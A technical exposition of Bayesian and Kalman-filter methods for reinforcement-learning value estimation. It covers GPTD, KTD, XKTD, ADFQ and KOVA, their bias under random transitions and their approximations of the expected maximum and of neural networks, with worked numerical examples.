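GPTD and KTD both treat a reward as a noisy measurement of V(s) − γV(s′). This works well on the two-state chain, where A always leads to B. When the next state is random, the basic versions of both methods converge to the wrong values, and their reported uncertainty still shrinks to zero.

### What the noise term has to absorb

The Bellman equation holds for the average over next states, but the agent observes only one of them. If E[V(s′)] is that average, the error in the reward equation for a single transition is

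n = (r − r̄(s)) + γ(V(s′) − E[V(s′)]).

The first part is randomness in the reward, which independent noise can usually represent. The second part is zero if s can lead to only one next state. Otherwise it depends on which next state occurred and on the values the agent is learning. The Kalman formulas assume that the noise depends on neither.

The 2003 version of GPTD and the basic KTD filter both make this assumption. Engel and colleagues consider white Gaussian noise in the rewards "relatively innocuous", but call the restriction to deterministic transitions "a serious handicap". The only exception to this restriction they mention is a discount factor of zero, which turns the method into ordinary regression on immediate rewards.

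### Why the fit favours values that vary less

Let U be a candidate value function. With white noise and enough data to outweigh the prior, the posterior mean is the U that minimises the sum of the squared residuals r − U(s) + γU(s′). For a given s, the mean of the residual is the Bellman error r̄(s) + γE[U(s′)] − U(s). Any mean square is the square of the mean plus the variance, so if the reward and the next state are independent given s,

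E[(r − U(s) + γU(s′))²] = (Bellman error)² + Var[r] + γ²Var[U(s′)].

The true value function makes the Bellman error zero, and Var[r] is the same for every U. The last term is smallest when U gives the same value to every possible next state. The fitted function therefore has some Bellman error, but its values vary less across possible next states than the true values do. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) proves the same identity for a Bellman equation with a smoothed maximum. For KTD, Geist and Pietquin show that random transitions bias the filter's cost function by the same variance term, multiplied by the squared length of the gain vector.

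Suppose A leads with equal probability and reward 0 to B or C. B ends the episode with reward 1, C ends it with reward −1, and the discount factor is 0.9. The true values are 0 for A, 1 for B and −1 for C. If half of the episodes go each way, then by symmetry the estimate for A is 0, and C's estimate is the negative of B's. With b as the estimate for B, the average squared residuals of an episode's two steps add up to

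(0.9b)² + (1 − b)².

The minimum is at b = 1/(1 + 0.81), or about 0.55. The total there is 0.45, compared with 0.81 at the true values. With a noise variance of 0.1 and independent priors of mean 0 and variance 1, the filter gives these results for B:

| Episodes | Estimate | Standard deviation | Error in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.546 | 0.12 | 3.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.552 | 0.012 | 36 |
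| 100,000 | 0.552 | 0.0012 | 359 |

After 1,000 episodes, the agent has received a reward of exactly 1 at B 500 times, yet it estimates B's value as 0.55. The transitions from A cause the error. Under the model, a reward of 0 on the way to B is evidence that V(A) = 0.9 × V(B), and a reward of 0 on the way to C is evidence that V(A) = 0.9 × V(C). Both can hold only if B and C have the same value, so these transitions move the two estimates closer together, even though the final rewards move them apart. Ordinary TD learning avoids this conflict because a transition from A changes only the estimate for A.

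A larger noise variance doesn't help, because it reduces the weight of both kinds of evidence equally. The estimate for A is right only because the errors in B and C cancel. A state that always leads to B with reward 0 is worth 0.9, but its estimate converges to 0.50. An agent choosing between that state and a sure reward of 0.6 would wrongly choose the reward.

This is the bias that Engel and colleagues noticed in 2003 and called "dampening".

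### Sampling or averaging the next states

One remedy is to draw two independent next states from the same state and action and multiply their residuals instead of squaring one. The mean of the product is the squared Bellman error, with no variance term. In the example, the true values give a residual of 0.9 when A leads to B and −0.9 when it leads to C. The product of two independent residuals is 0.81 half the time and −0.81 the other half, so its mean is zero, the correct squared Bellman error for the true values.

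Leemon Baird proposed this in 1995. As *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) points out, it requires a simulator that can restart from the same state, so an agent with only recorded data can't use it. The problem still influences new algorithms. *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026), for example, trains language models with a Bellman residual that covers a whole trajectory, partly to avoid needing a second sample.

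An agent that knows the transition probabilities can instead keep the average over next states in the measurement, as Ho and colleagues do. The equation for A becomes 0 = V(A) − 0.45V(B) − 0.45V(C). The true values satisfy this equation exactly, so the noise term only needs to represent the randomness of the reward.

If the rewards are deterministic as well, no noise remains, and the exact posterior is concentrated on a surface that is difficult to sample from. Ho and colleagues then add artificial noise to make sampling easier, but find that the resulting posterior can give substantial probability to policies that never reach the goal, even though the exact posterior rules those policies out.

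### The 2005 repair

Engel and colleagues wanted a method that needs neither a simulator nor the transition probabilities. They started from the decomposition of the return into its mean and a residual, D(s) = V(s) + ΔV(s). Since D(s) = r + γD(s′), the noise in the reward equation is

n = ΔV(s) − γΔV(s′).

They then assume that the residuals at different steps are independent and Gaussian, with the same variance σ². Each residual appears in two successive noise terms. The residual at s′, for example, has a coefficient of −γ in the equation for the step into s′ and of 1 in the equation for the step out of it. The model therefore gives neighbouring noise terms a covariance of −γσ², and all other pairs a covariance of zero. For a complete episode, the covariance matrix is

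```
          1+γ²   −γ     0    …     0     0
           −γ   1+γ²   −γ    …     0     0
Σ = σ² ×   …
            0     0     0    …   1+γ²   −γ
            0     0     0    …    −γ     1
```

This matrix is tridiagonal, meaning that its only nonzero entries are on the diagonal and next to it. The last diagonal entry is 1 because the final step has no next state. The formulas for the posterior of V(s) stay the same, with this Σ in place of σ²I. If the designer knows how the variance of the return differs between states, Σ can include a separate variance for each state.

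The matrix equals σ²HHᵀ, where H is the matrix that turns values into expected rewards. This makes it possible to remove the correlations by a change of variables, known as whitening:

1. Start from r = HV + N for a complete episode, where H is square and invertible.
2. Multiply both sides by H⁻¹, which has 1 on the diagonal, γ just above it, then γ² and so on. This gives H⁻¹r = V + H⁻¹N.
3. The new noise has covariance H⁻¹(σ²HHᵀ)(H⁻¹)ᵀ = σ²I, so it is white.
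4. Each entry of H⁻¹r is the discounted sum of the rewards from one state to the end of the episode.

The repaired model is therefore ordinary Gaussian process regression on the observed returns. This approach is Monte Carlo estimation, and the 2005 algorithm is MC-GPTD.

In the example, an episode through B has returns of 0.9 from A and 1 from B. An episode through C has returns of −0.9 from A and −1 from C. The regression averages the returns for each state separately, so the estimates converge to the true values of 0 for A, 1 for B and −1 for C.

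### Why a wrong noise model gives the right values

The residuals are not independent, because returns from two successive states in an episode share every reward except the first, as Engel and colleagues acknowledge in their longer manuscript. The tridiagonal matrix also misdescribes the actual errors, which are uncorrelated over time because each has mean zero given everything that happened before its step. In the example, the error is 0.9 or −0.9 at A and always 0 at the next step, so the two errors have zero covariance, whereas the model sets it to −0.9σ².

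The problem with the original model is therefore that the error at A depends on the next state, whose value is also part of the measurement, and not that the errors are correlated. A return measures V(s) alone, so the equation contains no next-state value for the fit to distort. Engel and colleagues defend the repair similarly, noting that Monte Carlo estimates converge to the true values even though the independence assumption is "clearly wrong".

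The false assumption wastes data. Suppose D always leads to E with reward 0, and E ends the episode with a reward of 0 or 10 with equal probability. The agent has reached E 1,000 times from other states but has visited D only once, in an episode that ended with a reward of 0. Regression on returns, with a separate entry for each state, estimates D's value as 0. By the Bellman equation, D is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. A white-noise filter with the settings used above would estimate about 4.1, provided every transition into E is deterministic. Engel and colleagues suggest that the overlap between returns may explain why TD methods that rely partly on bootstrapping often do better than pure Monte Carlo estimation.

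Unlike ordinary regression on returns, GPTD can update its estimates at every step instead of waiting for the episode to end. The equivalence is exact only for complete episodes. For a task that never ends, it holds in the limit of an infinitely long trajectory.

### The ten-state random walk

Engel and colleagues compared the two noise models on a line of ten states. Each episode starts in state 1 and ends in state 10. At each step the agent moves right with a fixed probability p and otherwise left, but a left move in state 1 leaves it there. Every state but the last gives a mean reward of 1, with noise of standard deviation 0.1. The researchers used ten values of p from 0.55 to 1, and ran each algorithm ten times for 400 episodes at each value. The kernel was Gaussian with a length scale of 1.

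When p was 1, so that moves were deterministic, both algorithms reached the same low error with almost identical learning curves. At lower values of p, the original algorithm settled on wrong values, usually well before the hundredth episode, while MC-GPTD remained consistent. The difference between them is therefore due to random transitions.

A simplified calculation, with no discounting, a separate entry for each state and unlimited data, shows how large the bias can be. With p = 0.55, an episode takes about 52 steps on average, so the value of state 1 is about 52, but the white-noise fit gives 2.5. Under its model, a step from state 5 to state 6 with reward 1 is evidence that state 5 is worth one more than state 6, and a step back is evidence that state 5 is worth one less. The agent makes nearly as many steps back as forward, so the evidence almost cancels and the estimates for neighbouring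 states are close.

### XKTD and least-squares temporal differences

Geist and Pietquin adopted the same noise model for their filter. They had also considered estimating the bias and subtracting it, or adding an auxiliary filter to remove it, but expected both to be difficult within the Kalman framework. A standard Kalman filter cannot use correlated measurement noise directly, so their extended version, XKTD, adds two numbers to the hidden vector: the residual of the current state and the noise in the current reward. Each step works as follows:

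1. Set the noise to the stored residual minus γ times a new residual, which has mean 0 and variance σ².
2. Store the new residual for the next step.
3. Treat the reward as hᵀθ plus the noise, with no other error, and apply the usual Kalman update to the whole hidden vector.

The computation still takes on the order of p² operations for p weights. With linear features and no drift in the weights, XKTD and MC-GPTD are the same algorithm.

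The stored residual removes the bias. Suppose the estimates in the example are already correct and the agent moves from A to B. The filter predicts a reward of −0.9 and receives 0, so it lowers its estimate for B, as the original filter would. But it also lowers its estimate of the residual at B, and so predicts a final reward below its estimate for B. The actual reward of 1 is higher than predicted, so the filter raises its estimate for B back up.

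Geist and Pietquin prove that, with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, XKTD minimises the squared differences between the estimated values and the observed returns, plus a penalty for departing from the prior. This links it to least-squares temporal differences (LSTD), a non-Bayesian method that chooses the weights θ so that

Σ φ(s)(r + γφ(s′)ᵀθ − φ(s)ᵀθ) = 0,

where the sum runs over all observed transitions. With a table, this means that the TD errors at each state average zero, which in the example gives the correct values. The white-noise fit satisfies the same equation with φ(s) − γφ(s′) in place of the first φ(s). That vector depends on the next state, and so does the error it multiplies, which is why the errors don't average out.

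LSTD is therefore unbiased in the example without using complete returns. But the matrix it maintains is not symmetric, so it cannot be a covariance matrix. Geist and Pietquin doubt that LSTD can provide the uncertainty information their filter does.

A more general version, LSTD(λ), replaces the first φ(s) with a sum that also includes the features of earlier states,

φ(sₜ) + γλφ(sₜ₋₁) + (γλ)²φ(sₜ₋₂) + …

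Setting λ = 0 in LSTD(λ) gives ordinary LSTD. With λ = 1 and complete episodes, the estimated next values cancel between successive steps, leaving the least-squares fit to the returns. If the residuals all have the same variance, XKTD minimises the same objective as LSTD(1), so its estimates are also unbiased in the long run. Engel and colleagues say that other noise covariances lead to Gaussian process versions of LSTD(λ), but they expect most choices to be meaningless for estimating values.

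On the Boyan chain, XKTD removed the bias of the basic filter. The true values fall by 2 for each state further from the end, because the mean reward is −3 and the mean step is 1.5 states. If we ignore the last move, a straight-line fit that assumes white noise has the values falling by only 1.8 per state, so the basic filter's estimates should be about a tenth too close to zero.

### Why the repaired noise model needs the original trajectory

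The repaired methods learn from returns, so their estimates depend on every action the agent took after leaving a state. In XKTD, each update uses the current TD error and the previous prediction error, which contains earlier ones. Geist and Pietquin conclude that XKTD cannot learn off-policy, so they offer no version of it for Q-learning.

Suppose A leads to B, where an exploring agent ends the episode by choosing at random between rewards of 1 and −1. The optimal policy always chooses 1, so A is worth 0.9. The returns from A are 0.9 or −0.9 and average 0, which is the value of choosing at random. The original white-noise filter can learn the correct value, because the transitions are deterministic and its equation for A uses the value of the best action in B, whichever action the agent takes. The repair therefore removes the bias from random transitions but makes the estimates depend on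 how the agent explores.

Geist and Pietquin suggest importance sampling as a possible solution. It weights each return by the ratio of its probability under the target policy to its probability under the policy the agent followed. In this example, returns that end with a reward of 1 get a weight of 2 and the others get 0. After ten random choices between two actions, only about one trajectory in 1,024 would have a nonzero weight.

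The order of the data also matters, because the covariance matrix links each transition to the ones before and after it. *Kalman meets Bellman* (Di-Castro Shashua and Mannor, 2020) describes this as an obstacle to using GPTD with deep neural networks, which often train on random samples from a store of past transitions. Isolated transitions have no neighbours in the sample, so their noise covariances are zero and the matrix is diagonal again. In the example with B and C, if every transition came from a different episode, the model would give steps from A a noise variance of 1.81σ² and final steps a variance of σ². The estimate for B would then converge to 0.69, which is better than 0.55 but still far from 1.

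### Moving the next state's value into the target

Di-Castro Shashua and Mannor use the bootstrapped target r + γV̂(s′) as the measurement, as Kalman Filter Q-Learning does, so their method does not need an intact trajectory. V(s) is then the only unknown in the measurement equation. They argue that the noise can therefore be assumed white, so their optimiser, KOVA, can learn off-policy and from shuffled transitions.

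In the example, transitions from A no longer affect the estimates for B and C, which converge to 1 and −1. The target for A is then 0.9 or −0.9 with equal probability, so the estimate for A converges to 0. The method removes the dampening without requiring complete returns or a second next state.

However, the white noise assumption now fails for a different reason. If the estimate for B is wrong by 0.5, every target computed from it is wrong by 0.45, and averaging more targets does not reduce that error. The filter still treats each target as independent evidence about A, so its uncertainty about A shrinks too much, as it does with moment updating in Bayesian Q-learning.

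Guo and colleagues describe this kind of regression on targets as a common way to learn optimal action values in a Bayesian framework. Tripp and Shachter's sensor noise allows for errors in the estimate of the next value, but the errors in different targets are still correlated. Representing those correlations would require a joint belief about the current and next values, which the reward equation provides but which is lost in regression on targets.

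## The maximum over actions and neural networks

The maximum over actions in the Bellman optimality equation makes the predicted reward a nonlinear function of the unknown weights, so the Kalman formulas are no longer exact. A neural network has the same effect, even when the agent only evaluates a fixed policy, because its output is not linear in its weights. In both cases the exact posterior is not Gaussian, so a filter that stores only a mean and a covariance must approximate it.

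### The expected maximum

Suppose the next state offers two actions, and the beliefs about their values are independent and normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The larger of the two means is 0, but the larger of the two values is positive with probability 75% and has an expected value of 1/√π, or about 0.564.

For normal beliefs with means μ₁ and μ₂, the expected maximum is

μ₁F(d) + μ₂F(−d) + ωf(d), with d = (μ₁ − μ₂)/ω.

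Here ω is the standard deviation of the difference between the two values, f is the standard normal density and F is its cumulative distribution function. In the earlier example, the two actions have estimated values of 5 and 4 and standard deviations of 0.1 and 3. The formula gives 5.76, although the larger mean is 5.

The gap grows with the number of uncertain actions. For independent standard normal values, it is 1.03 with four actions and 1.82 with eighteen. It is smaller when the values are positively correlated, falling to 0.18 for two actions with a correlation of 0.9. It disappears as the variances go to zero, so it matters most early in learning.

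Q-learning is better known for the opposite error, overestimation. When estimates are noisy, the action with the highest estimate is often one whose estimate happens to be too high, so the maximum of the estimates tends to exceed the true maximum. Using the expected maximum is correct if the beliefs are correct, but it makes the overestimation worse if the means are already too high.

Kalman Filter Q-Learning ignores the gap and uses the maximum of the means. Suppose the belief about Q(s,a) also has mean 0 and variance 1. The agent receives a reward of 0 and reaches the state with two standard normal action values, with a discount factor of 0.9 and no other noise. The target is 0 with a variance of 0.81, so the update leaves the mean of Q(s,a) at 0 and reduces its variance to 0.448. The exact posterior has a mean of 0.318 and a variance of 0.346, because the agent has learned that Q(s,a)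 is 0.9 times the larger of two uncertain values.

### Assumed density filtering Q-learning

Jeong, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Assumed Density Filtering Q-learning*, keep the maximum as a random variable. Their method, ADFQ, stores a mean and a variance for each state-action pair, which describe an independent normal belief about the action value. An update has three steps:

1. Find the density of the largest next value. The maximum equals x if one action has the value x and all the others are lower, so the density is Σ f_b(x) Π F_c(x). The sum runs over the actions b and the product over all other actions c, with f_b and F_c the density and cumulative probability of each belief.
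2. Convert this into the density of r + γ max Q(s′,b), multiply it by the current belief about Q(s,a), and rescale. The result is the posterior.
3. Replace the posterior with the normal distribution that has the same mean and variance.

The third step is assumed density filtering, which mixture updating in Bayesian Q-learning also uses. A designer can add a small noise variance to the target to allow for random transitions.

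With two actions, the posterior mean and variance have exact formulas, which give the correct 0.318 and 0.346 in the example. Jeong and colleagues know of none for more than two actions. Their algorithm replaces each cumulative probability with a simpler function, which equals 1 above the mean and falls off as exp(−z²/2) at z standard deviations below it. It then fits a normal curve to the peak of each term in the sum and uses the mean and variance of the resulting mixture. The computation grows with the square of the number of actions.

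This approximation becomes exact as the variances go to zero, but with large variances it can fail to capture any of the gap. In the example, it leaves the mean of Q(s,a) at 0, as the maximum of the means does. If the two next actions instead have means of 1 and 0, the exact update moves Q(s,a) to 0.67, the maximum of the means moves it to 0.50, and the approximation moves it only to 0.42, because it includes the worse action in the average without the full upward correction for uncertainty. A lower target may still help an agent whose estimates are too high, and Jeong and colleagues present their update as a remedy for overoptimism in Q-learning.

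They also prove that with two actions the means eventually follow the Q-learning rule, if the agent visits every state-action pair infinitely often and the variances go to zero. The learning rate is then σ²(s,a) / (σ²(s,a) + γ²σ²(s′,b) + σ_w²), where b is the best action in the next state s′ and σ_w² is the noise variance. They give numerical evidence, but no proof, that the variances go to zero.

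ADFQ is overconfident in the same way as moment updating, so shrinking variances are not always a good sign. In the earlier example of a state s that always leads to an unexplored state t, the first ADFQ update correctly reduces the variance of s from 1 to 0.45. Repeating the transition should change nothing, but after 100 updates the variance is 0.008.

### ADFQ's experiments

Jeong and colleagues first compared ADFQ with Q-learning and KTD-Q, the version of KTD that learns optimal action values, on Loop and Maze, two tabular problems from the 1998 paper on Bayesian Q-learning. Loop has nine states and two actions. In Maze, the agent collects flags before leaving. Each problem had a deterministic version and one in which the agent's move went wrong 10% of the time. All three algorithms learned from the same randomly generated trajectories, of 10,000 steps in Loop and 30,000 in Maze. Averaged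 over ten trials, ADFQ's estimates approached the true action values fastest. KTD-Q's estimates approached them only in the deterministic Loop and diverged in the other three cases.

For Atari video games, Assumed Density Filtering Q-learning (ADFQ) uses a neural network with two outputs for each action, a mean and a transformed standard deviation. The ADFQ formulas compute a new mean and standard deviation after each transition, and the network is trained to reproduce them. The network therefore has no probability distribution over its weights. Although all its outputs share weights, the update treats the values as independent.

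Jeong and colleagues compared ADFQ on six games with two standard methods: the deep Q-network (DQN), which is Q-learning with a neural network, and Double DQN, a variant designed to reduce overestimation. Training lasted 10 million steps, or 5 million for Pong, with three random seeds. ADFQ scored clearly higher than both methods in Enduro, Boxing, Asterix and Kung-Fu Master, which have 9 to 18 actions. It performed about as well as they did in Pong, which has six. Breakout, with four, was an exception, and Jeong and colleagues point out that it is the only game of the six without moving objects that interfere with the agent.

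This pattern fits their claim that ADFQ helps most when there are many actions and a lot of randomness, although six games and three seeds are limited evidence. The results do not show that restoring the expected maximum caused the improvement, because every game has more than two actions, so the algorithm used the approximation.

### The unscented transform and KTD-Q

Geist and Pietquin keep both sides of the optimality equation uncertain. KTD-Q predicts the reward as Q(s,a) − γ max Q(s′,b), and needs the mean and variance of this prediction and its covariance with each weight. It estimates them with the unscented transform, a method that passes a few carefully chosen weight vectors through the exact formula. For p weights with mean m and covariance P, it works as follows:

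1. Find a triangular matrix L for which LLᵀ = (p + κ)P. (This is a Cholesky decomposition, and κ is a number that the designer chooses.)
2. Form 2p + 1 weight vectors, called sigma points. One is m, and the others come from adding each column of L to m and subtracting it from m.
3. Give m a weight of κ/(p + κ) and every other point a weight of 1/(2(p + κ)). The sigma points then have exactly the mean m and covariance P.
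4. Compute the predicted reward for each point, taking the maximum separately each time.
5. Calculate the weighted mean and variance of these predictions and their covariance with the weights. Add the noise variance σ² to the variance.
6. Divide the covariance by the variance to get the Kalman gain, and update the mean and covariance as usual.

The method needs no derivatives, which is useful because a maximum has no derivative where two actions tie. For a linear prediction, it gives the same result as the ordinary Kalman filter.

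The earlier example has three unknown values, Q(s,a) and the values of the two next actions. With κ = 0, each sigma point changes one of them by √3, or 1.73. Raising either next value raises the maximum to 1.73, whereas lowering it leaves the maximum at 0, since the other action is still worth 0. The weighted average is 0.577, close to the true 0.564. The predicted reward is therefore −0.52, with a variance of 1.54. The agent receives 0, which is higher than predicted, so it raises Q(s,a) and lowers both next values. With negligible noise, the methods compare as follows:

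| Method | Mean of Q(s,a) | Variance of Q(s,a) | Mean of each next value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalman Filter Q-Learning | 0 | 0.448 | 0 |
| ADFQ, exact formula for two actions | 0.318 | 0.346 | 0 |
| KTD-Q | 0.337 | 0.351 | −0.152 |

KTD-Q closely approximates the exact posterior for Q(s,a). It also updates its value estimates for the next state and stores the resulting correlations, so it does not count the same evidence again when a transition repeats.

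The transform works less well with many parameters. A table for the 1998 maze has 1,056 entries, so with κ = 0 the sigma points lie 32 standard deviations from the mean and each has a weight of 1/2,112. For four independent standard normal action values, the estimated expected maximum is then 0.06 instead of 1.03. Setting κ so that p + κ = 3 keeps the points closer to the mean, but gives the central point a weight of −351. With ten actions, the computed variance of the maximum would be −3.3. A variance can't be negative, and using this value can reverse the direction of an update. This sensitivity may help explain why KTD-Q diverged even in the deterministic maze. Jeong and colleagues likewise blame poor scaling with the number of parameters, as well as KTD-Q's assumption of deterministic transitions.

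Geist and Pietquin's test of KTD-Q was smaller and deterministic. The agent had to balance a pendulum on a cart by pushing left, pushing right or doing nothing. The reward was 0 until the pendulum fell and −1 when it did. The value function had 30 features, ten for each action. The agent learned from 1,000 episodes of about ten random actions each. Every 50 episodes, Geist and Pietquin tested the current policy 100 times, for up to 3,000 steps (five minutes of balancing) each time. They averaged the results over 100 trials.

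KTD-Q learned nearly optimal policies after a few tens of episodes and eventually balanced the pendulum for the full 3,000 steps. Q-learning, with the same features and data, never balanced it for more than a few tens of steps. This is strong evidence that KTD-Q can learn from little data when transitions are deterministic and there are few weights.

### Linearising a neural network

The unscented transform also works when the value function is nonlinear in its weights. Geist and Pietquin showed this on a three-state problem designed to make TD learning diverge. All rewards are 0, so every true value is 0, and a single parameter determines all three estimates through an exponential formula. The TD estimates diverged, while KTD's parameter moved in the right direction. The random transitions cause no bias here because the true value is the same in every state.

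The number of weights in a neural network becomes a problem for KTD. Di-Castro Shashua and Mannor count 2(2d + 1) network evaluations per update with d weights, because each of the 2d + 1 sigma points requires a value for the current state and one for the next. That is 1,362 evaluations for a network with 340 weights and about 4 million for one with a million.

The extended Kalman filter is a much cheaper alternative. It replaces the network with a linear approximation around the current weights m,

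V(s;θ) ≈ V(s;m) + g(s)ᵀ(θ − m),

where g(s) is the gradient of the network's output with respect to its weights. The gradient takes the place of the feature vector, and the usual Kalman formulas apply. Backpropagation, the standard way of training networks, computes the gradient in one backward pass.

The approximation does not account for how the gradient changes within the range of plausible weights. Suppose a network's output is max(0,θ), a rectified linear unit with a single weight, and the belief about θ has mean −1 and standard deviation 1. The gradient at −1 is zero, so the extended filter computes zero variance for the output and does not update the belief about θ, whatever the target. But θ has a 16% probability of being positive, and the expected output is 0.08. The unscented transform with κ = 2 includes a point at 0.73, so it estimates the expected output as 0.12. A large network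 has many units, and a unit that is inactive for one input may be active for another, but the computed variance for any particular input can still be too small.

### The KOVA optimiser

Di-Castro Shashua and Mannor's optimiser, KOVA, applies the extended Kalman filter to bootstrapped targets, which it calculates with a separate, fixed set of weights. Any maximum over actions in a target is therefore a plain number, and KOVA, like Kalman Filter Q-Learning, ignores the difference between the expected maximum and the maximum of the expected values.

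For a batch of N targets, let δ be the list of differences between the targets and the network's outputs, and R the covariance of the target noise. KOVA looks for the weights that minimise

½ δᵀR⁻¹δ + ½ (θ − m)ᵀP⁻¹(θ − m).

The first term is the usual squared error, with less emphasis on noisy targets. The second penalises changes to the weights, most heavily in directions where earlier data have left little uncertainty. The Kalman update minimises this objective exactly for the linearised network:

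1. Put the gradients for the N inputs in the columns of a matrix G.
2. Add drift to the covariance by multiplying P by 1/(1 − η), where η is a small constant.
3. Compute S = GᵀPG + R and the gain K = PGS⁻¹.
4. Add αKδ to the weights and subtract KSKᵀ from P.

The matrix S has only N rows, so the agent never has to invert the much larger P. The learning rate α is an addition to the Bayesian formula, which would set it to 1. In some experiments KOVA needed 0.1 or 0.01.

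Di-Castro Shashua and Mannor say the objective reduces to ordinary squared error when P is zero and each target has a noise variance of N. But when P is zero, the gain is also zero and the weights cannot move. The penalty disappears instead when P is very large. A noise variance of N is still a sensible default, because N similar targets together then have the same influence as one target with a variance of 1.

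KTD processes one transition at a time, whereas KOVA can update on random batches of stored transitions. However, the filter treats a stored transition as new evidence each time it is sampled.

KOVA still needs the full covariance matrix, whose size grows with the square of the number of weights. In one of its experiments, the network has 10,504 weights, so the matrix has 110 million entries and takes up about 440 megabytes at four bytes per entry. A network with a million weights would need 10¹² entries, or about 4 terabytes. Using the matrix's symmetry would only halve the memory needed.

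### KOVA's results

The first test was a 4 × 4 maze with a network of 340 weights. KOVA quickly learned to solve the maze, but KTD failed. Running 5,000 steps took under ten minutes with KOVA and almost four hours with KTD. The two methods had different priors, and KOVA learned from batches of 32 stored transitions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of replacing the unscented transform with a linear approximation.

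Di-Castro Shashua and Mannor compared KOVA with Adam, a standard optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight, in a 10 × 10 maze. The agent received an image of the maze and learned action values with the larger network. They used both optimisers with double Q-learning, which selects the next action with one set of weights and evaluates it with another. Across 100,000 steps and eight runs, KOVA reached higher success rates than Adam did with any of the three learning-rate settings tested, but it took 29% longer to run.

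The remaining tests used five simulated robots in the MuJoCo physics engine (Swimmer, Hopper, HalfCheetah, Ant and Walker2d). KOVA replaced Adam as the optimiser for value estimates in three widely used algorithms: proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which learn from the current policy's data, and soft actor-critic (SAC), which also learns from older data. Runs lasted one or two million steps, with eight random seeds. KOVA increased the reward in most cases and left it about the same in the others.

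The extra running time depended heavily on the algorithm:

| Algorithm | Extra time with KOVA |
|---|---|
| PPO | 44–57% |
| TRPO | 55–60% |
| SAC | 254–482% |

With SAC, training the Ant robot took about 42 hours instead of seven.

KOVA's learning rate and drift constant varied between robots, while each algorithm used the same Adam settings for all five. Some of the improvement may therefore come from tuning. On Swimmer and HalfCheetah, Di-Castro Shashua and Mannor found that PPO's actions were more random with KOVA and that rewards rose with this randomness. They suspect that the extra exploration helped. If so, the higher rewards are only indirect evidence that KOVA estimates values better.

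### Smaller covariance matrices and sampled weights

Di-Castro Shashua and Mannor suggest two ways to reduce the memory KOVA needs. One is to keep only the correlations between weights in the same layer. A network with a million weights split equally among ten layers would then need a tenth of the entries, or 0.4 terabytes. The saving is small if one layer has nearly all the weights. In the network for the 10 × 10 maze, the first layer has 10,100 of the 10,504 weights, so this would save only 7%.

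Kronecker factorisation goes further by approximating a layer's covariance with two small matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for its outputs. For that first layer, the two matrices would have about 20,000 entries in total instead of 102 million. ACKTR, an earlier actor-critic method, uses factors of this kind, and KOVA outperformed it on all five robots. The two methods also update their policies differently, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to the factorisation.

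The other suggestion is to apply the filter only to the last layer, which outputs a weighted sum of features. The earlier layers compute those features and are trained by ordinary gradient descent. In the maze network, the last layer has 404 weights, so its covariance matrix needs only 163,216 entries. Because the output is linear in these weights, the linear filter's formulas apply without linearisation.

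This version leaves out uncertainty about the features. As in any linear filter, two states with the same features get the same value and the same variance, even if the agent has visited only one of them. The features also change during training. Suppose training doubles every feature and halves every last-layer weight. The value estimates stay the same, but their standard deviations double without any new data unless the agent rescales the covariance. An agent that uses these uncertainties to explore would have to correct the covariance whenever its features change.

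A low-rank approximation can cover the whole network. Without drift, each measurement subtracts one term, KSKᵀ, from the prior covariance, so the agent can store the prior and a limited number of directions in which it has learned something. For a million weights, 20 directions take 80 megabytes. If the agent discards a direction, the variance in that direction rises, which makes the agent too cautious. Storing 20 directions of remaining uncertainty instead takes the same memory but is riskier, because it sets the variance in all other directions to zero.

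The agent can also store several possible sets of weights and no covariance matrix. Langevin sampling produces them by adding noise to gradient descent,

θ⁺ = θ − (ε/2)∇U(θ) + √ε z,

where U is the negative logarithm of the posterior density, ε is the step size and z is standard normal noise. After many small steps, the visited weights are distributed approximately according to the posterior, which need not be Gaussian. *Fast Value Tracking for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Shih and Liang, combines this kind of sampling with Kalman-based value learning. Twenty samples of a million weights take 80 megabytes.

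The step size affects how accurate the samples are. For a single weight with a normal posterior of variance 0.2, a step size of 0.02 gives samples with a variance of 0.205, but a step size of 0.4 gives a variance of 0.4, twice the correct value. Small steps make successive samples similar, so the agent needs more of them. Sampling also does not correct the overconfidence that comes from treating bootstrapped targets as independent observations.

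### A filter for non-Gaussian beliefs

The generalised filter that Arnaoutis and colleagues published in July 2026 is based on the fact that the conditional expectation of a value, given an observed reward r, is the function u(r) with the smallest mean squared error. If u must be a straight line, its slope is the Kalman gain. A polynomial or a neural network could represent a curved relationship.

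The method can represent the belief with an ensemble of sampled weight vectors. Each sample θᵢ predicts its own reward r̂ᵢ, including a random noise term, and the linear version updates θᵢ to θᵢ + K(r − r̂ᵢ). The agent estimates K from the covariances within the ensemble.

For optimal action values, each sample's prediction contains its own maximum over the next actions, so averaging over the samples estimates the expected maximum. With two independent standard normal values and 1,000 samples, the estimate would be 0.564 with a standard error of 0.026. This accuracy does not depend on the number of weights, whereas the unscented transform's accuracy does.

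A linear update can still give the wrong variance. Suppose the agent knows that one action is worth 0 and believes the other is worth V, with mean 0 and variance 1 under a normal distribution. It then observes the larger of the two values without noise. If it observes 2, V must be 2, so the variance is 0. If it observes 0, V is below 0, with a mean of −0.80 and a variance of 0.36. The best linear update leaves a variance of 0.27 in both cases.

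Arnaoutis and colleagues correct this by fitting a second function, which predicts the covariance from the observed reward. They write the covariance as LLᵀ so that no variance can be negative, and they make L linear in the reward. They then rescale the samples' deviations from the mean to match the predicted covariance. A surprising reward can therefore increase the estimated uncertainty, which is impossible in a linear Kalman filter. A linear L could not reproduce the sudden change from 0.36 to 0 in the example, but they also propose using a neural network for L.

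Polynomial chaos can replace the ensemble. It writes each uncertain weight as a polynomial in standard random variables, for example

θ = a₀ + a₁ξ + a₂(ξ² − 1),

where ξ is standard normal. The mean is a₀ and the variance is a₁² + 2a₂², so three coefficients describe a skewed distribution without sampling error. The number of coefficients rises quickly, however. With 100 random variables, a polynomial of degree two has 5,151 coefficients for every weight. New noise at each step would add more variables, so the method has to compress the expansion repeatedly.

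The first test problem is the damped spring described earlier, where the filter learned faster than ordinary TD. The exact weights for comparison came from the Riccati equation, which gives the optimal values for linear systems with quadratic costs. Arnaoutis and colleagues used a Gaussian prior and a noise variance of 0.01. The problem is a weak test of the new features because the transitions are deterministic and the value function is linear in its weights, so an ordinary Kalman filter could handle it without samples.

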